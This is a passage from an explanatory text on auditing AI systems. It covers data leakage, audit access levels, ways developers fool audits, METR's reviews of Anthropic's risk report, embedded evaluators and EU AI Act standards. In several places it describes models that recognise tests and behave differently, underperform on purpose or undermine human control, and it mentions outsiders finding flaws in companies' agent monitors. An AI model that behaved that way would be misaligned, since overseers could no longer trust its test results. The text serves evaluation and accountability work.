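When a test is inconclusive, an evaluator may find the answer in the training data, the code or the developer's records, if the developer grants access. Published reports rarely contain enough detail to settle the question. Readers of the civil-war papers, for example, could not see the leaks. Researchers can truthfully report that they filled in missing values and kept a separate test set without making clear which they did first.

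### Code, data and checklists

Shared code and data let an outsider rerun the analysis and inspect each step. The inspection is necessary because rerunning faulty code gives the same wrong number every time. Princeton University's project on leakage therefore counts a study as irreproducible if a bug in the analysis changes its findings, even when the code runs without failing.

An outsider can use the model info sheet mentioned earlier, in which a developer argues that each type of leakage is absent, to see where to look. The manufacturer of the skin-cancer classifier would have had to explain how it knew that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. It would have had to compare patient identifiers, and would have found the 120 melanomas from overlapping patients. But a developer can fill in the sheet falsely, and an outsider can verify the answers only by reproducing the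 analysis. The sheets also cover only leakage.

REFORMS (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is broader. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on its checklist of 32 questions, which covers topics such as study design, data quality, leakage, uncertainty and the limits of the conclusions.

There is little evidence that such checklists work. Info sheets would have exposed the leak in all four faulty civil-war papers, but the people who checked this had invented the sheets and already knew about the leaks. A better test comes from animal research. Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019) ran a randomised trial with 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, in which some authors had to complete the ARRIVE reporting checklist. No paper in either group complied with it fully. Reporting of how the animals were kept improved, from 52% to 74% of papers, but no other item clearly did. Machine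 learning checklists might do better, but an assessor has no good reason to treat a completed form as proof of anything until someone has checked the answers.

### Four levels of access

| What the assessor may use | Errors the assessor can find | Errors the assessor can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Impossible figures, small samples, missing groups, some weak baselines | Leakage, wrong labels, results left out |
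| Queries to the model | Failures on new cases, unequal treatment, safeguards that give way | The cause of a failure, how the developer got its own score |
| Training data and code | Shared patients, leaky preprocessing, scoring bugs | Discarded versions, rules that staff ignore |
| Staff and internal records | Abandoned tests, incidents, differences between the tested and sold versions | Whatever nobody recorded or will talk about |

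An assessor with only the classifier's original report could work out that 40 melanomas in darker skin are too few. With query access, the assessor could run the classifier on 300 new melanomas. If it found 275 (91.7%), that would be below the reported 94.0%, but chance could explain the gap. The patient identifiers would show whether it did. Only the manufacturer's records would show whether it had tried ten versions and reported the best, in which case 376 out of 400 would not have been enough.

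Researchers disagree about how much of this access an audit needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always be able to query the model, because queries don't expose trade secrets, the same audit works on very different systems, and the developer can't blame a bad answer on anything but the system. They accept that queries can't establish what developers intended or whether developers followed good practice, but they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary. An audit tailored to each system's inner workings would be hard to repeat across an industry.

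Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for going further with the most capable models. Developers use these models internally long before release, so a test of the finished version may come too late. Apollo cites a 2026 incident that arose much earlier in development and involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and querying the model reveals little about those procedures. The two positions are largely compatible. A hiring tool or a skin-cancer classifier does its damage after release, and an assessor can learn most of what matters from new cases and the training records.

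The nonprofit evaluator METR has worked at several of these levels. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but had too few sufficiently hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged, based partly on information from Anthropic, that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model for ten business days, and relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and the company's own scores on 212 benchmarks.

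### Passing without complying

Cen and Alur's point that a bad answer can only come from the system depends on the auditor querying the system that customers use. A developer can instead send the auditor's queries to a different model. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The classifier's manufacturer could submit a slow, accurate version for assessment and sell a cheaper one, or have dermatologists secretly answer the auditor's queries.

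Choosing the audit data is even easier. Suppose the manufacturer has photographs of 200 melanomas in darker skin, and the classifier finds 160 of them (80%). The manufacturer gives the auditor 40 of the photographs, 37 that the classifier gets right and three that it misses. The auditor measures a sensitivity of 92.5%, even though every label and calculation is correct. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) showed that a dishonest company can make such a sample closely resemble the full data, so that the selection is hard to detect. The auditor can guard against this by drawing the sample at random from a complete patient register or by collecting separate data. New York's bias audits offer little such protection, because the employer or vendor supplies the data.

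A developer who knows the test items in advance can also correct the system's answers to those items without improving its other answers. Secret, freshly drawn items prevent this until the developer has seen them.

### What an audit can guarantee against a manipulator

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study theoretically how much an auditor can conclude if the company may change its model after the audit. They call an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays accurate for any model the company might switch to that would have given the auditor the same answers. The auditor lists every model of the permitted type that fits those answers and compares the best and worst of them. If these two are close, the company gains little by switching.

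With a simple model, a few well-chosen questions can be enough. Suppose a program flags every lesion wider than some secret limit, and the auditor has 1,023 lesions of different widths. The auditor asks about the lesion of middle width, then the middle one in whichever half must contain the limit, and so on. Ten questions locate the limit among the lesions, which determines the program's answers for all 1,023. The company cannot then change any of those answers without contradicting one it has given or switching to a different type of program.

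No such shortcut exists for modern neural networks. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions does better than picking them at random. Even random questions guarantee very little. Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on 1,000 of a population's 100,000 melanomas, and it finds 920. If the company could substitute any model that gives the same 1,000 answers, the new model could miss all of the other 99,000 or find them all, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%. If the company has to keep the model it had before the auditor drew the sample, the ordinary 95% interval applies, which is 90.2% to 93.5%. An auditor therefore gains far more from making sure the model stays the same than from choosing better questions.

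### Proving which model was tested

The simplest check is to buy the product anonymously and give it photographs that the audited version has already classified. If the two versions disagree on 2% of photographs, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of exposing the difference. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an auditor has to compare the distribution of answers over many replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) made this comparison for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the models Meta had released. Services often compress a model to save money, so the difference needn't be fraud, but a safety score for the original would not automatically apply to the compressed version.

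Cryptography offers stronger evidence. Before the audit, the developer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if any number in the file changes. The hash identifies the file, but the developer could still answer queries with a different model. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that an answer came from the model with that hash, without revealing the model. These proofs take a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

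An alternative that needs less computation uses processors with a sealed area that signs a statement identifying the program and model it ran. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and colleagues (2025), applies this to safety benchmarks so that the developer and auditor don't have to reveal their secrets to each other. This method requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and the security of the sealed area.

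These techniques establish only which model answered. If an auditor used them in a test on 40 hand-picked photographs, the result would still be misleading. They also do not help when a model recognises tests and behaves differently in use, because the model that answered the test is still the right one.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second general assessment of the dangers from its models. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, is unlikely. Three of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. According to a commentary,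 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

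That last doubt matters most for anyone who treats the report as evidence. Suppose Anthropic's methods would give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high (both figures are invented). The verdict then raises the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only about 1.6. METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold for long, because capabilities grow. If Anthropic made the same argument about a stronger model, METR could reasonably reject it.

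The private version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, though, because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report, with no independent look at the systems. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions. It is somewhat reassuring that such a critical review was published, but a veto means that the public might never learn of a worse one.

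METR had much deeper access for a second review, published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic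 was not close to the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The November review came from a new arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving access like an employee's. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

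| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; METR and Goodfire on separate terms |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
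| Company's control | Can require redactions in set categories | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides whether material falls into one of the categories. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's assessors have more specific jobs. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

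OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the assessors credible but said the promise was unmet. An assessor with a fixed scope can answer the agreed question well but may miss problems that nobody anticipated when setting the scope.

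Broad access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and indicate which findings relied on redacted evidence. Apollo has negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. If evaluators lacked such rights, readers could not tell whether a finding had little evidence behind it or the company had removed the evidence.

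### Whether independent testing is worth it

The strongest argument for independent testing is that outsiders with access keep finding vulnerabilities. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks, as METR reported in October. Both companies employ capable security staff who have good reason to look for such flaws, but an outsider brings different assumptions and has no stake in a product launch.

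The staff time these investigations require is a serious objection to them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 28 person-weeks on one question at one company, and the answer was still uncertain. METR estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A small manufacturer of medical software could not support many such investigations.

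Auditors can save money by checking the developer's tests instead of running their own. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues prefer this approach in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), partly because auditors who design and run a test are poorly placed to judge its quality. They acknowledge that relying on the developer's tests carries more risk of rubber-stamping. For the classifier, auditors could sensibly check all of the manufacturer's records and also run their own test on a few hundred new photographs, which the manufacturer can't prepare for.

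Confidentiality is also a concern, because every evaluator with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on company premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but the evaluators then depend on the company for their tools.

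Skilled assessors are also scarce. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that reviewers need expertise in the kind of system they are reviewing, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Assessors also have to test an agent as a whole product, because the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Lam and colleagues, who model parts of their framework on financial auditing, want AI auditors to have standard training and accreditation. They also observe that clients' confidentiality agreements keep most AI audits unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell good auditors from bad ones.

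The hardest objection to answer is that testers depend on the developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties and shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. Money is less of a problem here, since Anthropic supplied free use of its models but paid METR nothing, and METR had raised commitments of about $71 million by August. METR's published criticism also counts against the idea that it flatters its hosts. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot make them leave.

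An audit can be reliable even if the audited company pays for it, since companies also pay their financial auditors. Lam and colleagues list safeguards used in other industries or proposed by researchers, such as legal liability for false assurance, a ban on selling other services to the same client, and government selection of the auditor. The EU's notified bodies, which assess some products before sale, work under similar rules. No comparable rules exist yet for evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support these evaluators' funding, access and independence.

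## How laws and standards turn test results into a verdict

An evaluator working inside an AI company can publish a critical finding but has no power to stop a release. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bars a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) from putting a high-risk system on the market until the system has passed a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. In many cases, however, the provider carries out that assessment itself.

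### From the legal text to the CE mark

Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Other systems are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment. The hypothetical skin-cancer classifier would be high-risk as a medical device.

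The Act sets essential requirements, such as the "appropriate level of accuracy" in Article 15, which describe a result in general terms without specifying how to measure it. Article 10 requires test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. This resembles the pre-registration described earlier, except that the provider does not have to deposit the plan with anyone.

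The provider then compiles the technical documentation, a file that an assessor or authority can inspect. It must contain dated and signed test reports, the main characteristics of the test data, and the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people. A file that gave only the classifier's overall sensitivity would therefore be incomplete.

Who assesses the file depends on the type of system. For hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses, the provider checks its own file and quality management. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body (an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products), unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. A medical device follows the procedure in medical device law, which requires a notified body for most diagnostic software. That body must also check the AI Act's requirements.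 If the assessment succeeds, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

National market surveillance authorities can later re-examine whether the system complies. They can demand the documentation, the training and test data, and, if nothing else is sufficient, the source code. They can then order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it. The provider also has to monitor how the system performs in use, though for the classifier this would reveal missed melanomas only if clinics reported later diagnoses to the provider.

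These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

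### What a harmonised standard changes

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the system does not conform. The side with that burden usually loses when there is little evidence, as the earlier discussion of small tests showed.

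Standards are voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes that a provider may interpret the law independently, but then gets no presumption.

The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a revised one. The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October.

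| Subject | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public comment closed in July |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Public comment opened in October |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project listed as begun in August |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project listed as begun in August |
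| Evaluating computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |

Older documents place accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft), but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's official standards portal, uses that number for a draft on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body, now lists accuracy as a separate project that began on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. DIN lists a draft text for the bias standard but none for accuracy or robustness, though the experts can presumably reuse earlier work.

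A provider therefore cannot yet obtain a presumption of conformity for accuracy, the requirement that most test scores are meant to support. EN 18286 does not provide one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering how a provider in any sector defines, runs and maintains its quality management system. The classifier's manufacturer could follow it fully, with a named person responsible for every test, and still sell a device that misses too many cancers. A buyer who sees "complies with EN 18286" on a brochure learns something about how the company manages quality, but very little about the classifier.

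The accuracy standard may not supply a number either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A document written for both exam marking and cancer detection is unlikely to specify how many melanomas a classifier may miss.

The draft on computer vision is closer to the classifier's test. iTeh's summary of prEN 18281 mentions requirements on reproducibility, unbalanced classes and divisions by zero. Division by zero is a problem for the program that calls every lesion benign, because it raises no alarms and its precision is therefore zero divided by zero. One scoring program might report this as 0%, another might report 100%, and a third might leave it out of an average. A standard can set one rule for such cases without anyone having to decide how much harm is acceptable.

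### What the draft on bias requires

Article 10 requires providers to look for biases in their data and deal with them, but it leaves much of the technical detail to the standards bodies, as *Standardised bias?* points out. According to DIN's page for the draft standard prEN 18283, its scope covers both biased data and bias that comes from the algorithm's design.

Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes the procedure. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, colour and ethnic origin. It chooses and justifies a metric for each risk, and sets its error tolerances before testing. All of this goes into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every fairness metric at once,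 so the provider has to say which one it is giving up.

The tests assume that the system is unacceptable until the provider shows otherwise. This matters a great deal for small groups. If the classifier's profile set a minimum sensitivity of 90% in darker skin, finding 36 of 40 melanomas would not be enough, because the true sensitivity could be below 90%. If the profile instead allowed a gap of five points between skin groups, the file would still fall short, because the true gap could be as large as 15 points.

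The draft thus puts the statistical burden on the provider, which has to prove once, with enough data, that its system meets the requirements. The presumption of conformity then puts the legal burden on the authority, which needs a good reason to reopen the case. This combination can work, but it works badly if a later standard accepts weak tests, because the authority would then have to show that a system fails the requirements even though the provider never proved that it met them.

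The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Facebook's job adverts show what providers could miss without outcome tests. Napolitano cites an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that in France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the listings did not target either sex. Equality bodies in France and the Netherlands found the system discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling, arguing that its algorithms look for the people most interested in each advert. Meta could be right, since its predictions of who would click may have been accurate for both sexes, but women would still have seen few adverts for mechanics.

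The draft may change before adoption, and it cannot address some problems. People affected by a system have no right to see its bias profile, which only the provider and the authorities hold. A job applicant rejected because of a badly chosen tolerance is unlikely to find out that the tolerance existed.

### Who writes the rules

Standards bodies have long written specifications for lifts and toys, but according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, nobody had used harmonised standards or the CE mark to attest to compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act. Private organisations are now helping to answer legal and political questions, such as whether a five-point gap between groups is discrimination, that engineers can't settle by measurement in the way they can test whether a lift cable holds a given load.

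A non-governmental organisation complained about this in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In a decision dated 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, and that it is trying to involve more of civil society. But she also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to work more openly, a request announced two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

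The finding clears the Commission's conduct but does not address whether the public can follow how a draft changes. Outside groups do take part. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation worked on the risk management standard and commented on a working draft of the bias standard. A confederation with staff can respond to a draft in a five-week consultation, but a patients' association that wanted a stricter limit on missed cancers would have to learn that the draft existed and find someone who could read it in time.

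### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, come under a different part of the Act, which involves no notified body or CE mark. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this.

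The Code requires internal and external validity, and reproducibility, meaning that others who use the same data, code and conditions get consistent results. Most of the failures in the preceding sections would breach at least one of these requirements. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the test has a problem with external validity even if every answer was marked correctly.

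The Code also requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might realistically misuse it, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. In addition to running their own tests, providers must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. But the providers themselves decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the model stays within that limit.

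Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it brings no presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard can bring that presumption, and according to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

The Commission can now check the results itself. The rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR and the other embedded evaluators lack this authority.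 However, the AI Office will face the same difficulties as they do, because models can recognize tests and testers can miss attacks.

### Should the law set the numbers?

The Act, the draft on bias and the Code all regulate how a provider reaches a verdict but largely let the provider set the acceptance threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the coming standards to do the same.

Critics object that this lets the regulated company set the standard it is judged by. Suppose the classifier's manufacturer had set the minimum for darker skin at 75% before testing, and justified it by the scarcity of data. The same result, 36 of 40 melanomas detected, would then demonstrate compliance, because the interval starts at about 77%. The manufacturer would have followed every step of the procedure, but its device might still miss more than a fifth of the melanomas in this group.

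A uniform threshold would prevent that, and it would let the public argue about one visible number. But no single number suits every use. A sensitivity of 90% may be an improvement for a family doctor who would otherwise rely on the naked eye, but a laboratory that screens donated blood for HIV could not accept a test that missed one infection in ten. People can also apply a threshold too rigidly, as they do in American hiring when they treat the four-fifths rule as a dividing line even in samples too small for it. A fixed minimum also tends to become the target, so a manufacturer that could reach 97% has less reason to try.

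Setting a threshold for each use would avoid most of this. Dermatologists and patients' groups could agree on a minimum for melanoma detection, and a regulator could adopt it. The work would be slow, and many uses have no such community of experts. Where no shared threshold exists, the provider should at least publish the one it chose, so that a doctor who thinks 75% is indefensible can say so before patients are harmed.

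Medical regulation has faced this problem for decades. EU medical device law sets no minimum sensitivity for a cancer detector either. The manufacturer has to define in advance what balance of benefit and risk is acceptable, given the current state of medicine, and support it with clinical evidence. Before anyone uses the device, an outside organisation with medical expertise, called a notified body, reviews that reasoning and can reject it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) lays down uniform quality management and procedural requirements for these assessments, so even here the rules concern procedure.

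For hiring software, nobody outside the company has to agree that the threshold is reasonable. The manufacturer chooses the threshold, runs the test and signs the declaration, and Napolitano adds that a provider may even declare that its system is not high-risk. The lack of legal thresholds is therefore a moderate weakness for the skin-cancer classifier and a serious one for CV-sorting software.

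### The assessor's verdict on the classifier

The manufacturer of the skin-cancer classifier submits its file to a notified body. The device had passed every item based on the original figures. The assessor goes through each item using the corrections from the earlier sections.

| Item | What the assessor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 90% of melanomas found, overall and in each skin group | Testable, but without a limit on false alarms |
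| Test plan | No dated plan, no list of versions tried | Missing |
| Separation of data | 120 of 400 test melanomas came from patients in the training data | Fault, corrected by excluding them |
| Sensitivity, all new patients | 257 of 280 (88.0% to 94.5%) | 90% not demonstrated |
| Sensitivity, lighter skin | 221 of 240 (88.0% to 94.9%) | 90% not demonstrated |
| Sensitivity, darker skin | 36 of 40 (77.0% to 96.0%) | 90% not demonstrated |
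| False alarms | 460 of 4,600 benign lesions | No limit to compare it with, and overlapping patients not removed |
| Labels | One reading of each biopsy, no follow-up of lesions called benign | Missing |
| Setting | No results from clinics outside the training data | Supports no claim about other clinics |
| Product | No proof that the tested version and cutoff are the ones on sale | Missing |

The verdict is that the manufacturer has not demonstrated conformity, so the assessor should withhold the certificate. The assessor has not found that the classifier fails, and it may well be a good device, but the manufacturer has the burden of proof.

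The manufacturer could close some of the gaps within a few weeks. It could hand over its development records, identify the exact version it tested, and have pathologists reread all the melanomas in darker skin and a sample of the benign lesions without seeing the classifier's answers. It could also remove the overlapping patients from the false-alarm count and recalculate the intervals by patient. But the development records could weaken its case, for instance by showing that the classifier was the best of ten versions on this test set.

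None of this paperwork can make the device pass. If the device scores 91.8%, the manufacturer would need almost 1,100 melanomas to demonstrate 90% overall, and it has 280. Limiting the device to patients with lighter skin would not help, because the interval for that group also starts at 88.0%, which is below 90%.

A new test is therefore necessary. The assessor could ask for 500 melanomas in each skin group, all from new patients at several clinics that supplied no training data. Before the first photograph is taken, the manufacturer would deposit the plan, a hash of the model's file and the decision cutoff. The plan would set a limit on false alarms, such as 15% of benign lesions, and count an unreadable photograph of a melanoma as a miss. Clinics would follow up for at least a year with patients whose lesions they had called benign, so that melanomas nobody biopsied could still be found.

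With 500 melanomas in each group, the classifier has to find at least 464 of them (92.8%) per group for the 95% interval to lie above 90%. If it passes in both groups, it also passes overall. Its chance of passing depends heavily on its true sensitivity.

| True sensitivity in both groups | Chance of passing in one group | Chance of passing in both |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | about 28% | about 8% |
| 94% | about 89% | about 79% |

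The current scores suggest that the true sensitivity is closer to 92%, so the manufacturer should improve the classifier or lower the decision cutoff before starting the test. It should use validation data to make the change and check that the extra false alarms stay within the limit.

Finding the patients is the hardest part. The original 5,000 images included only 40 melanomas in darker skin, so collecting 500 at that rate would take 62,500 images. Hospital archives could supply confirmed cases much faster, and these are acceptable for measuring sensitivity if they resemble the cases in ordinary clinics. But archives contain only the melanomas that a doctor thought worth a biopsy, so the manufacturer would also need the follow-up study to see whether the classifier finds the others.

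Under EU medical device law, a notified body can issue a certificate that restricts a device to certain patients or requires further studies after it goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration set a similar condition in January 2024 when it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors assess suspicious skin lesions. It required the manufacturer to do more testing in groups that had supplied few melanomas to the original studies. A conditional certificate for the hypothetical classifier would be defensible only if the results for lighter skin had cleared 90% and the instructions stated plainly that sensitivity in darker skin could be as low as 77%. Doctors could then refer patients with darker skin to a dermatologist regardless of the classifier's result.

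If the classifier finds 436 or fewer of the 500 melanomas in either group in the full test, that group's whole interval lies below 90%, and the assessor can reject the device as not meeting the requirement. If the lower of the two counts is between 437 and 463, the interval includes 90%, so the test doesn't show whether the device meets the requirement, and the manufacturer still gets no certificate.
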